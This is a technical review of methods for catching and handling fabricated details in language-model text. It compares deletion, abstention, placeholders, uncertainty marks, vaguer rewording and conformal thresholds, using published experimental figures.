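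Withholding would have removed far more fabricated details than the original model's own repairs did. Gemma corrected or properly retracted only about 17% of the fabricated details that the probes flagged. Asking it to reconsider also did little to separate real errors from false alarms. It kept 37% of the correct details that the probes flagged by mistake, but in the training data it also kept 39% of the fabricated ones.

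*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) reports an experiment that actually deleted whole claims. It used RAGTruth, a collection of generated answers and summaries in which people have marked every passage that the source does not support. A trained detector first flagged 916 of 2,700 texts as suspect. A program split these into claims, and Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model, estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The system deleted every claim with an estimated probability below 0.5.

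Of the 6,921 claims that the researchers could match to the human markings, 1,206 were unsupported. Deletion removed 1,035 (86%) of these, but also 1,549 (27%) of the claims that nobody had marked, or about 1.5 for every unsupported claim removed. The share of claims that were unsupported fell from 17% to 4%. Across all 916 texts, 64% of the wording remained. The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 texts that people had judged free of error.

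This is a much higher price than in the Gemma counts, although the verifier ranked claims well, with an AUC of 0.88. The threshold accounts for part of it. Raising the threshold makes the system delete more claims, and the extra deletions get steadily worse:

| Threshold | Unsupported claims deleted | Other claims deleted | Price of the extra deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 952 | 1,098 | 1.2 |
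| 0.50 | 1,035 | 1,549 | 5.4 |
| 0.90 | 1,098 | 2,217 | 10.6 |

Moving from 0.10 to 0.50 removed 83 more unsupported claims and 451 more good ones, or 5.4 good claims for each additional unsupported one. The average for the whole filter at 0.50 is only 1.5. For someone who considers an unsupported claim three times as bad as a missing good one, using the filter at 0.50 is therefore better than not using it, but 0.10 is better still.

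Deleting whole claims also discards correct details in claims that are rightly flagged. One summary stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the prison term but not the date, and deletion removed both. Withholding only "March 26" would have kept the prison term, which is the more important detail.

The number of texts that became free of error is less clear. One language model used as a judge flagged unsupported content in 94% of the original texts and 54% of the edited ones, while another flagged it in 99% and 95%. Both were too strict, since people found unsupported content in only 81% of the originals, and the true improvement could be larger or smaller than either estimate.

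Tests that delete only the names of things come from work on image captions. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to detect objects that a model mentions but that are not in the picture. GPT-5 then removed the flagged objects from the caption and changed as little else as possible. On captions for 500 photographs, with each model always choosing its most probable next word, the share of fabricated objects fell from 15.2% to 5.2% for LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, and from 8.0% to 4.3% for the newer Qwen3-VL.

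Zohrabi and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision (the share of mentioned objects that are in the picture) with recall (the share of objects in the picture that the caption mentions). F1 stayed at about 75% for both models, which the researchers take to mean that the captions remained as useful as before. But precision rose, so recall must have fallen for F1 to stay the same. If precision is one minus the fabricated share, the figures imply that the LLaVA captions lost about 8% of their correct objects and the Qwen3-VL captions about 3%.

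By this estimate, both sets of captions lost a little over one correct object for every two fabricated ones removed. But the edits removed about 70% of LLaVA's fabricated objects and only half of those from Qwen3-VL, the better model. One would expect this from a detector that, like this one, takes the overall rate of fabrication into account. When fabrication is rare, the detector needs stronger evidence to flag an object, so it removes fewer correct objects and misses more fabricated ones.

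### Declining to answer hard questions

Obeso and colleagues also used their probes to make models abstain on SimpleQA questions. If any token's probe score exceeded 0.5 while the model was answering, the system discarded the answer and gave a reply such as "I don't know". For Llama-3.3-70B, the share of questions attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and accuracy on the attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%.

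Multiplying the two figures gives the outcome per 100 questions asked:

| Model | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 | 55% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 | 46% | 86% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 | 61% | 87% |
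| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 | 71% | 87% |

Abstention greatly reduced errors but also removed about half of the right answers, and more for the two models that were wrong most often. Obeso and colleagues conclude that this loss is too great for a system that people expect to be both accurate and helpful.

For Llama-3.3-70B, most of the drop in wrong answers came from answering fewer questions. The system withheld 57 answers per 100 questions, and 80% of them were wrong. Because 72% of all the model's answers were wrong, withholding 57 at random would have removed about 41 wrong answers, compared with the 45 that the probe removed. The probe's advantage was proportionally larger among the remaining answers, where it kept 9.6 correct ones, compared with about 5.3 under random withholding.

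The result looks better as a ratio, with only one right answer lost for every four wrong ones removed. This is again an effect of the base rate, because when nearly three in four answers are wrong, even a crude filter removes mostly errors.

SimpleQA is indirect evidence about withholding spans, because the system discards the whole answer if it contains a single suspicious token. Longer answers are more likely to contain one. Most answers also centre on a single fact, so withholding just the suspicious span would leave little useful information, unlike in a biography. The losses per answer in this test therefore do not predict the losses per text from withholding spans.

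The opposite case, where most answers are right, shows how the price rises as a system withholds more. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a detector that estimates from the model's internal activations, before the model writes anything, whether it is likely to get a question wrong. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 85.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. Withholding the least confident fifth of the answers, then another fifth, then a third, had these effects per 100 questions:

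| Answers kept | Accuracy of those kept | Wrong answers removed in this step | Right answers lost in this step | Right lost per wrong one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 91.6% | 7.6 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 95.6% | 4.1 | 15.9 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 97.7% | 1.7 | 18.3 | 10.6 |

If giving a wrong answer is five times as bad as withholding a right one, cutting the number of answers from 80 to 60 is worthwhile, but cutting it from 60 to 40 is not. Accuracy still rises with the second cut, so it is a poor guide to when to stop withholding more answers.

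### Which correct details a filter removes

At a false-positive rate of 10%, the system withholds a tenth of the correct entities. This would be more worrying than a random loss if most of them were rare names and exact figures, which a reader is least likely to know already.

There are reasons to suspect the latter. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on labels that mark some true but obscure facts as fabricated. A language model's uncertainty is also likely to be higher for rare facts, even when its output is correct. Yeh and colleagues found that some uncertainty scores are often high for informative content such as named entities.

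The SimpleQA results are consistent with this. At the threshold Obeso and colleagues used, the probe flagged 83% of Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers and 55% of its right ones. On long answers, a probe for the same model flagged 72% of fabricated entities and only 10% of correct ones. The thresholds differ, but that probably explains only part of the gap. If the scores for correct and fabricated entities follow two bell curves of equal width, flagging 83% of fabricated entities in long answers would mean flagging about 20% of correct ones, still far below 55%. A plausible explanation is that long answers contain many easy names, which any detector would leave unflagged, while the right answers on SimpleQA are mostly facts the model has learned only weakly.

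Obeso and colleagues sorted entities into types such as people, dates and organisations, and found a broadly similar AUC for each. This makes it less likely that the probe fails badly on one type, but it could still withhold correct entities of one type more often than another. AUC measures ranking within a type, and the probe could give dates higher scores than people, whether right or wrong. A single threshold would then withhold a larger share of correct dates than of correct names, even if the AUCs were identical. Entity type is also a poor guide to rarity, since both Paris and a village of 200 people are places.

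A direct test would group correct entities by how well known they are and compare false-positive rates across groups. None of the studies above reports such a test. Robertson and colleagues estimate how well known a subject is from page views, the length of its Wikipedia article and the number of links to it, among other things. Researchers could apply the same measure to the names a filter withholds.

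Extra detail gives a checker more opportunities for false alarms. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tested this on 138 answers that two people had judged free of fabrication. A language model that checked the answers against a reference answer flagged 52.9% of them. After the researchers cut each answer down to its core, the model flagged 23.2%. The researchers attribute the false alarms to details that go beyond the reference but aren't false.

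Length alone could explain most of this drop, because the cuts shortened the average answer from 48 words to 16. If every word had the same small chance of triggering a false alarm, the rate would have fallen to about 22%, almost exactly what happened. So the experiment shows that adding correct details makes a false alarm more likely, but not that those details trigger more false alarms per word than the core of the answer.

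Counting all entities equally would hide any bias against rare details. Suppose that 64 of 80 correct entities are common knowledge and 16 are rare, and that the filter withholds 5% of the common ones and 30% of the rare ones. It then withholds 3.2 common entities and 4.8 rare ones, or 8 in all, for an overall false-positive rate of 10%. But if a rare detail is worth three times as much to the reader as a common one, the text has lost 16% of its value. Goren and colleagues address part of this problem by counting information instead of entities, but the details that narrow things down most are not always the ones that matter most.

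Counting withheld mentions can also exaggerate the loss. If a text names a person three times and the system withholds one mention, the reader loses almost nothing. Zohrabi and colleagues found that captions often repeat correct objects but usually mention fabricated ones only once.

### A medical dose and a minor date

How much a detail matters affects both the harm of getting it wrong and the loss from leaving it out. The threshold w/(1 + w) depends only on their ratio, because the penalty w is the harm of a wrong detail divided by the value of a right one. Suppose someone reading a biography out of curiosity comes across the year a minor politician moved house. If a wrong year is about as bad as a right one is useful, then w = 1, and the system should include the year whenever it is more likely right than wrong. For a drug dose that a reader may act on, a wrong figure might be 99 times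 as bad as a right one is useful, which raises the threshold to 0.99. If each detail has a probability p = 0.9 of being right, and a right detail is worth 1 point, including the year gains 0.8 points on average and including the dose loses 9, so the system should include the year and withhold the dose.

Obeso and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B for a treatment plan for a woman with mania three days after giving birth. Its answer recommended 600–900 mg of lithium a day, which the researchers describe as too low for acute mania, and overstated how safe lithium is during breastfeeding. They had also altered a version of the model while training a probe, and that version's answer named lithium and other drugs without doses and was more cautious about breastfeeding. The researchers consider the second answer safer but less detailed. The missing details include the other drugs' doses, which they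 had not criticised.

Leaving out a dose is harmless only if the reader can get it elsewhere. If the omission itself does harm m, measured on the scale where a right detail is worth 1, the system should include the detail when

p > (w − m) / (1 + w)

With w = 99 and m = 9, the threshold for the dose falls from 0.99 to 0.90. The value of m is close to zero for a doctor with a drug handbook within reach, but it may be higher for a nurse without one in an emergency.

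Dates in a biography and doses need different thresholds. A threshold of 0.99 would remove most dates from a biography, while a threshold of 0.5 would let through doses with almost an even chance of being wrong. Prasad and colleagues used an even lower cut-off. Their probe scores are close to true probabilities, so flagging at a 0.7 chance of fabrication means keeping any detail with more than a 0.3 chance of being right. For a system that withheld what it flagged, this would correspond to w = 0.43, which treats an error as less than half as bad as a missing correct detail. For doses, the system would have to flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being fabricated. Few detectors can separate right from wrong well enough to clear many doses at that level, so the system would withhold nearly all of them and would do better to look them up.

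## What to write in place of a withheld span

After flagging a span, a system still has to decide what the reader will see there. Take the draft sentence "Amelia Earhart was born in Kansas on July 27, 1897". The place, month and year are right, but she was born on July 24. A system that doubts the date has four options:

| Action | Text after the edit | What the reader learns about the date | How it can mislead |
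|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Amelia Earhart was born in Kansas on [date withheld]. | The system had a date but did not trust it | The gap implies that the rest of the sentence is sound |
| Silent deletion | Amelia Earhart was born in Kansas. | Nothing | The text looks complete |
| Mark | Amelia Earhart was born in Kansas on July 27, 1897 (unsure). | A date, with a warning | The false date stays, and unmarked text looks checked |
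| Less specific statement | Amelia Earhart was born in Kansas in 1897. | The year | The reader may think that nobody knows the exact date |

### Placeholders, deletions and marks

A placeholder makes the gap visible, so a reader who needs a missing date knows to look it up. A placeholder such as "unsure from here" can also replace the entire rest of a text. But a placeholder implies that something real belongs there, which misleads the reader if the draft invented the thing itself and not just its name.

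Silent deletion produces the smoothest text but gives readers the least information about what was removed. This matters most in lists. If a draft lists a drug's side effects as nausea, headache and liver damage, and the system deletes the last because it is unsure, the reader sees a list of two that looks complete. Deletion may also make readers trust the remaining text more. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which removing false statements from a chatbot's replies raised people's trust. The added trust is reasonable if the filter caught every error, but readers cannot identify the ones it missed.

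A mark keeps all the information and leaves the reader to decide whether to rely on it, but the reader may not know what the mark means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people who use chatbots, some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the reply was correct. Others took it as the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer. Words are no clearer. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) point out in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* that nobody knows exactly how probable "likely" or "I guess" is. Ellinger and Groh (2026) note in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* that "probably March 10, 1879" also leaves open whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

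Marks change what people do, though not always for the better. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting the uncertain parts of a reply made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. In their own experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and source labels had a small effect on how people judged a reply, but it disappeared once people learned whether the reply was correct.

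Zhang and colleagues, who built the SpanUQ probe, warn that highlighting a few spans may also lead readers to infer that someone has checked the rest. The risk is greatest for falsehoods that the model repeats consistently, which go unmarked. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed could accept a correct answer labeled low-confidence, but a wrong answer labeled high-confidence destroyed their trust. An unmarked error in a partly highlighted text is close to a wrong answer labeled high-confidence.

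### An early system that learned to leave gaps

Singh, Cambronero and colleagues (2023), in *FormaT5*, trained a model to write placeholders in the rules that tell a spreadsheet which cells to colour. A user might ask it to highlight students who "have middle school ID" and scored above average. The request and column headings give the model enough information to write most of the rule, but they don't show how the sheet labels middle-school students. FormaT5 writes a rule that requires an above-average mark and uses a placeholder for the text the ID must contain. If the user has highlighted an example row, a search program then finds text that fits that row. Otherwise, a second model predicts the missing text.

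The training examples contained no placeholders, so the loss had to teach the model when to use one. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the right token and h the probability that it gives to the placeholder. The loss for that token is

loss = −(1 − h) · log[p / (1 − h)] − α · log(1 − h)

where α sets the price of a placeholder. Suppose α = 0.5 and the model gives the right token a probability of only 0.05. Without a placeholder the loss is 3.00. If the model moves 90% of its probability to the placeholder and shrinks everything else in proportion, the loss falls to 0.30 + 1.15 = 1.45. For a token that the model gets right with probability 0.95, the same move raises the loss from 0.05 to 1.16. Training thus pushes the model towards placeholders only where it would probably be wrong.

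To see whether this worked, Singh and colleagues compared FormaT5 with a version they had trained without placeholders. FormaT5 wrote placeholders for 90.8% of the constants that the other version got wrong, and for only 2.4% of those the other version got right.

These rates are far better than those of the detectors for names in prose, but the task is easier. The rules' grammar allows placeholders only where a constant belongs, and often the request doesn't include the missing constant. The gap is also temporary, whereas a gap in a biography stays unless the system or the reader looks up the fact.

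### Replacing a doubtful detail with a vaguer one

A less specific statement avoids both the gap and the doubtful detail. Jiang and colleagues compare statements by how many possibilities they leave open. "Born on July 27, 1897" leaves one day open, "born in 1897" leaves 365, and saying nothing leaves every day open. Abstention is then the vaguest option, and a system can choose a level of detail between it and the full date.

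Selective Abstraction, the method of Goren and colleagues, makes this choice separately for each atomic claim. The language model that wrote the text also does all the editing:

1. It splits its reply into atomic claims, each made up of an entity and one fact about it.
2. It gives every claim a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of ever vaguer versions. Each version changes one detail and must follow logically from the version before it. The series ends with an empty statement.
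4. It scores these versions, using the confidence of the original claim as a starting point. A vaguer version should score at least as high, because it is true whenever the original is.
5. A simple rule picks the most specific version whose score exceeds the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
6. The model rebuilds a fluent text from the selected claims, with instructions to add nothing.

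For Earhart's date of birth, the scores might look like this:

| Version | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Born on July 27, 1897 | 55 |
| Born in July 1897 | 74 |
| Born in 1897 | 88 |
| Born in the 1890s | 96 |
| Born in the 19th century | 99 |

A threshold of 85 selects the year, and a threshold of 90 selects the decade. With the same scores, deletion would drop the date of birth at either threshold. Goren and colleagues also propose a way to derive the threshold from a target risk.

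The method depends on each version following from the previous one. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps by hand and found that 96.2% were valid. In 2.6%, the model had changed a different part of the claim, which made it unclear whether the new version followed. In the remaining 1.2%, the new version did not follow.

### Measuring how much information is left

To compare abstraction with deletion, one has to know how much a vaguer claim is still worth. Goren and colleagues use a formula for how far the claim narrows things down. Let E be the set of all entities of the same type, such as all people, and let E_c be the subset for which the claim is true. With |E| for the number of entities in E,

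I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| / log|E|

A claim that is true of everyone scores 0, and one that is true of a single person scores 1. Wikidata, a large public database of facts, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. This gives

born in London: 1 − log(20,313) / log(12,352,844) ≈ 0.39

born in England: 1 − log(135,340) / log(12,352,844) ≈ 0.28

Deleting the claim loses 0.39, while replacing "London" with "England" loses only 0.12, so the replacement keeps about 70% of the claim's information. Making three doubtful birthplaces vaguer in this way loses slightly less than deleting one.

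The measure assumes that every person in Wikidata is equally likely to be the subject and that Wikidata represents the world fairly, although it favours well-known people. Coverage is summed over all claims, so information shared by overlapping claims is counted more than once. A text that states "born in London" and "born in England" scores 0.67, although the second claim adds nothing to the first.

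The scale also differs between types of entity. "Born in London" is true of one person in 608 and scores 0.39, but a fact true of one river in 608, from a list of 10,000 rivers, would score 0.70. False claims also count as information under this definition, so removing a wrong birthplace lowers coverage as much as removing a right one, and even a perfect filter would fall short of 100%.

Goren and colleagues tested the database counts on 500 claims by having GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, estimate the same numbers from web searches. The two sets of information values correlated at 0.75, and half of the pairs differed by less than 0.05. But the average difference was 0.135, slightly more than the difference between the values for "London" and "England". The measure is too noisy to rank two versions of a single claim, though some of the noise averages out over a reply with 50 or 60 claims.

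### How abstraction compares with deletion

Goren and colleagues tested five models on two sets of prompts: 183 requests for biographies from a benchmark called FactScore, and 76 questions from LongFact. Another model checked each claim against Wikipedia. The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 100, for deleting doubtful claims and for making them vaguer:

| Model | FactScore: deletion | FactScore: abstraction | Reduction | LongFact: deletion | LongFact: abstraction | Reduction |
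|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 35.6% | 14.0 | 12.5 | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 26.3% | 36.4 | 29.0 | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 16.8% | 32.4 | 27.9 | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47.0 | 40.3 | 14.2% | 15.8 | 14.0 | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.9 | 41.1 | 10.5% | 30.3 | 27.3 | 9.9% |
| Average | 47.2 | 38.5 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 22.1 | 13.2% |

Abstraction did better in all ten comparisons. The largest reduction was 35.6%, but it is small in absolute terms because GPT-5.2 already made few errors on these biographies.

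Part of the advantage comes from measuring risk as the share of remaining claims that are wrong. Suppose 4 of 10 claims are wrong and the system catches 2 of them. If it deletes them, 2 of the remaining 8 are wrong, a risk of 25%. If it replaces them with true but vaguer claims, 2 of 10 are wrong, a risk of 20%, although the reader faces the same two errors in both cases.

The ordered series of versions may also matter less than rewriting at all. Compared with rewriting each doubtful claim in one step, the full method lowered AURC by only 7.1% on FactScore and 8.3% on LongFact. For gpt-oss-120b, it gave no gain on FactScore.

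Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, found a much smaller benefit with a stronger model. GPT-5.4 answered all 2,280 LongFact prompts, and a program split the answers into 11,705 claims. The system could keep each claim, replace it with one vaguer version or delete it. A supported claim scored 1 point in its original form and 0.6 in its vaguer form, a deleted claim scored 0, and an unsupported claim scored −1. The average score per claim was 0.846 for the unedited answers, 0.902 with deletion and 0.913 with the vaguer option.

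The published rates show why the last step is so small. About 92% of the claims were supported before any editing, leaving roughly 900 unsupported. Even a perfect selector could have fixed only about 250 of these by making them vaguer, because the vaguer versions of the rest were also unsupported. The real system used about 260 vaguer claims and let through about 16 more unsupported claims than deletion did. At these thresholds, deletion would score higher if the penalty for an unsupported claim were more than about nine times the credit for a supported one.

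Goren and colleagues also tested whether the edited replies were more useful. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, compared 100 pairs of original and edited replies three times each. It wasn't told which was which, and it could search the web to check facts. By majority vote, it preferred the edited reply in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. One person judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the model's majority vote on 25.

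The result depended on which model wrote the reply. For the four open models, the edited version won 55 comparisons and lost 9. For GPT-5.2, it won 3 and lost 12, even though GPT-5.2 had the largest reduction in AURC on FactScore. In many of the losses, both replies were about equally correct and the original contained more detail.

Editing also raised the average time per reply on ten biographies, from 109 to 281 seconds for gpt-oss-120b and from 8.5 to 80 seconds for gpt-oss-20b, even with the claims processed in parallel. Letting the models reason for longer before answering took about as long (231 and 89 seconds) and reduced errors less. For gpt-oss-120b, longer reasoning lowered the risk only from 81% to 79%, while abstraction at a threshold of 80 lowered it to 64% and kept 76% of the information.

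### Training a model to choose the level of detail

A model that gave the right level of detail in its first draft would not need these extra steps. In November 2026, Ellinger and Groh reported trying to train four open models to do this, using the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 prominent people. They asked each model every question 20 times and looked for the most specific answer that at least 16 replies shared. If the replies gave different days for Albert Einstein's birth but nearly all gave the year 1879, they trained the model to answer "1879". If there was no such answer, they trained it to answer "I don't know".

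Their score rewards detail and punishes errors. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. A correct answer scores between 0 and 1, depending on how much it narrows down a period of 1,000 years. For a correct year, this is

log(1,000 years / 1 year) / log(1,000 years / 1 day) ≈ 0.54

and for a correct day it is 1. If a model has a 90% chance of getting the year right and a 60% chance of getting the full date right, giving the year earns 0.9 × 0.54 − 0.1 ≈ 0.39 on average, and giving the date earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20.

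Ellinger and Groh compared the trained models with a crude alternative that cuts every answer to the same level, such as the year. They picked the level that scored best on the test questions themselves, which favours this alternative. The scores, multiplied by 100, were:

| Model | Dates: original | Dates: one fixed level | Dates: trained | Places: original | Places: one fixed level | Places: trained |
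|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | −34.1 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 | −12.0 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 | −19.3 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

Many wrong dates contained the right year. Shortening Ministral's dates to just the year raised their accuracy from 38% to 75%. Training beat the fixed level for the three smaller models, though the difference was negligible for LFM's dates. For Gemma, the largest model, training did worse than the fixed level on dates, and on places it did slightly worse than no training.

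Gemma also did badly on other kinds of question it was not trained on. Ellinger and Groh compared the original and trained versions, ranking correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers. The original did better in 1,103 comparisons, and in 916 of these it abstained while the trained version answered wrongly. Ellinger and Groh suspect that the rule of 16 out of 20 led Gemma to answer too often. Like SpanUQ's labels, the training targets reflect agreement rather than truth, so training can reinforce a falsehood that the model keeps repeating.

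### Text that is safe but useless

Any system penalized for errors can avoid them by being vague. Goren and colleagues print a biography of the film director George Cukor written by gpt-oss-20b. At a threshold of 98, the risk fell from 70% to 17%, but only 18% of the information remained, and the text ended with "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." The model was instructed to leave out such empty statements when rebuilding a text, but it included this one.

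A lower threshold of 75 kept 68% of the information and still had a risk of 38%. It replaced a wrong date of birth with "the 1890s", which is correct, but kept a false date of death, August 11, 1993, in full, although Cukor died in 1983. Vaguer wording helps only where the confidence score is low, and no threshold turns a draft with mostly wrong claims into a good biography.

Accuracy alone does not show whether an answer is useful. Jiang and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter model more accurate than GPT-4o on a set of hard questions by letting it answer less precisely, but their scoring did not penalise general answers. Ellinger and Groh tested the extreme case by giving the same generic reply, such as "an author", to every question of a given type. Under their ranking, which places a true but empty answer above a wrong one, these replies won more often than they lost against every model,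 trained or not.

One remedy is to set a minimum level of detail and delete any claim that falls below it. This rule would keep "born in the 1890s", which helps a reader place Cukor in history, and delete the sentence about his old age, which is too vague to help.

### Errors that rebuilding adds

Rewriting a whole text can damage parts that were not supposed to change. To test this, Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 500 rebuilt replies with the claims selected for them. Of about 24,500 claims, 95.6% were preserved in full, 2.0% were preserved in part, 2.1% were missing, and 46 claims (0.2%) were distorted.

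This test looked only for lost or changed claims, but an example in the same paper shows that the rebuilt text can also contain new ones. A draft about the 1967 outbreak of Marburg virus stated that laboratories used African green monkeys to develop polio vaccines. In the rebuilt version, the monkeys "were later used to develop vaccines". The added "later" is wrong, because the laboratories had imported the monkeys for vaccine work. A system could catch such additions by splitting the rebuilt text into claims again and checking that each one follows from a selected claim.

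Letting a model revise its whole reply freely is worse than Selective Abstraction. When Goren and colleagues asked the models to remove or weaken anything uncertain, the risk at the same coverage was on average 11 percentage points higher on the biographies and 4.5 points higher on LongFact. Free revision also removes supported claims. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) reports that a judge had labelled as supported about a third of the claims that GPT-6 Astra retracted from a set of paragraphs. The GPT models were at least twice as likely to retract an overstated claim as a supported one, but the paragraphs contained about ten times as many supported claims.

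Placeholders, marks and simple deletions avoid this problem because a program can make them without changing any other word. A program can also abstract dates, since "July 27, 1897" contains "1897". To abstract places, it needs a database that lists London as part of England.

### Text that depends on a withheld span

Later sentences often rely on an earlier detail. If a system withholds the name of a prize, a later mention of "the prize" has nothing to refer to. If it withholds a year of birth, an age calculated from that year may stay in the text and be wrong. If it withholds the year but keeps a correct age and date elsewhere, the reader can still work out the year.

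Goren and colleagues checked ten biographies, containing 619 claims, by hand for the first of these problems. They found 114 cases where one claim needed another to make sense. In 15 of them, at some threshold, the system weakened or dropped the supporting claim and left the dependent one unchanged. The dependent claim was still clear from the surrounding text in all but 4 of these. The model scores all the claims in a reply together, which may be why related claims tend to become vaguer at similar thresholds.

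However, a clear claim can still pass on an error. Qwen3-4B wrote that the American footballer Darrius Heyward-Bey won the Biletnikoff Award, a prize for college players that he never won. At a threshold of 99, the system removed that claim but kept the description of the award, and the rebuilt text used this description to illustrate "the level of competition he faced". A reader would probably conclude that he had won the award.

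A system can reduce these problems by recording which claims depend on which. When it withholds a claim, it can rescore the dependent claims without the withheld detail and drop any that now lack support. If it uses placeholders, giving every mention of a withheld person the same label, such as "[person A]", at least shows readers which sentences are about the same person.

When a detail is withheld, the hardest false assumption to notice in the remaining text is that its subject exists. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made up more than 60,000 plausible names and terms, such as "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones and discarding any that appeared in a very large text collection. Models were much better at rejecting these inventions when asked directly whether they existed. With little time to reason, gpt-oss-20b failed to abstain on only 4.7% of questions about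 whether an invented event, work or place existed, but on 80.4% of questions about where it was or took place. Some replies declined to give a date or place but still assumed the thing was real. "The Battle for Wagner took place in [year withheld]" would mislead in the same way.

Even a refusal can contain new errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had abstained from answering. In 23 of them, the model added specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 (17.2% of all 64) contained fabricated claims. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 28%. A fixed phrase such as "[date withheld]" avoids this risk, but any explanation or suggestion a model writes in place of a withheld span needs the same check as the original text.

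Asking the model whether something exists before withholding a detail about it would catch some invented entities, but not reliably with every model. Gemma 3 12B failed to reject 47.5% of the invented events, works and places even when asked whether they existed.

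## Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee

Setting the threshold at 0.9 doesn't guarantee that at most one biography in ten will contain an error. Few scores match true probabilities closely enough for this, and a threshold for single claims doesn't directly control the chance of an error somewhere in the text. Bedi and colleagues found that off-the-shelf detectors run on medical summaries at the default threshold of 0.5 also often missed too many errors. In five of seven combinations of detector and source, 16–20% of summaries contained a false sentence that the detector had not flagged, above the target of 15%.

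Measuring the errors is more reliable. The developer labels the claims in a sample of texts, called the calibration set, and picks a threshold that would have worked on them, with a small correction for chance. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, supplies the correction. It assumes nothing about how the language model or the score works, but it requires new texts to come from the same source as the calibration texts.

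### From 99 labelled texts to a threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied conformal prediction to atomic claims. Their system splits a text into claims, scores each one and keeps those that score above a threshold. Suppose one calibration text makes these claims about Amelia Earhart:

| Claim | Confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She was an aviator | 0.98 | true |
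| She was born in Kansas | 0.90 | true |
| She flew solo across the Atlantic in 1932 | 0.80 | true |
| She was born in 1899 | 0.70 | false |
| She worked as a nurse's aide in Toronto | 0.60 | true |
| She married in 1933 | 0.40 | false |

The lowest threshold that removes every false claim from this text is 0.70. It also removes the true claim about Toronto, which scored lower than the false year. For a text with no false claims, the lowest such threshold is zero.

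The developer finds this threshold for each of 99 calibration texts, sorts the 99 values and uses the 90th smallest. A new text also has a lowest safe threshold, but finding it would require checking the claims. If the new text comes from the same source as the calibration texts, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the developer's threshold is high enough to remove every false claim from the new text.

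For n calibration texts and an acceptable failure rate α, the rule is to use the k-th smallest threshold, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With n = 99 and α = 0.10, k is 90. If no two texts share a threshold, the true success rate is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 91% here, so the rule is not much stricter than it needs to be. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine calibration texts, because with fewer, k is larger than n.

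### How much GPT-4 had to leave out

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, with 50 prompts from each of three collections. They labelled every claim themselves because they had found extensive errors in the crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 write five more answers and counted how many supported it. The approximate results were:

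| Task | Error-free answers before | Error-free answers after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | one-half |
| Search questions (Natural Questions) | 78% | 93% | one-quarter |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 75% | 90% | one-tenth |

Most biographies lost about half of their claims, so the removals were not concentrated in the difficult ones. Almost every biography became shorter, and about one in five still contained an error.

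The researchers also tried a looser standard, under which a biography passed if at least 70% of its remaining claims were true. This removed fewer claims, but the researchers describe the gain as small.

To check the guarantee, they split each collection in half 1,000 times, each time choosing a threshold on one half and testing it on the other. On average, the share of error-free answers was very close to the target. The share varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which is unsurprising with only 25 texts in each half.

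### What exactly the guarantee covers

Mohri and Hashimoto bound the chance that a text still contains any error. Other methods bound the average share of errors, and some also state how likely that bound is to hold, given that the calibration set is a random sample.

| Method | Quantity it keeps below the target | Does it allow for an unlucky calibration set? |
|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Chance that a text keeps any false claim | No, it holds on average over calibration sets |
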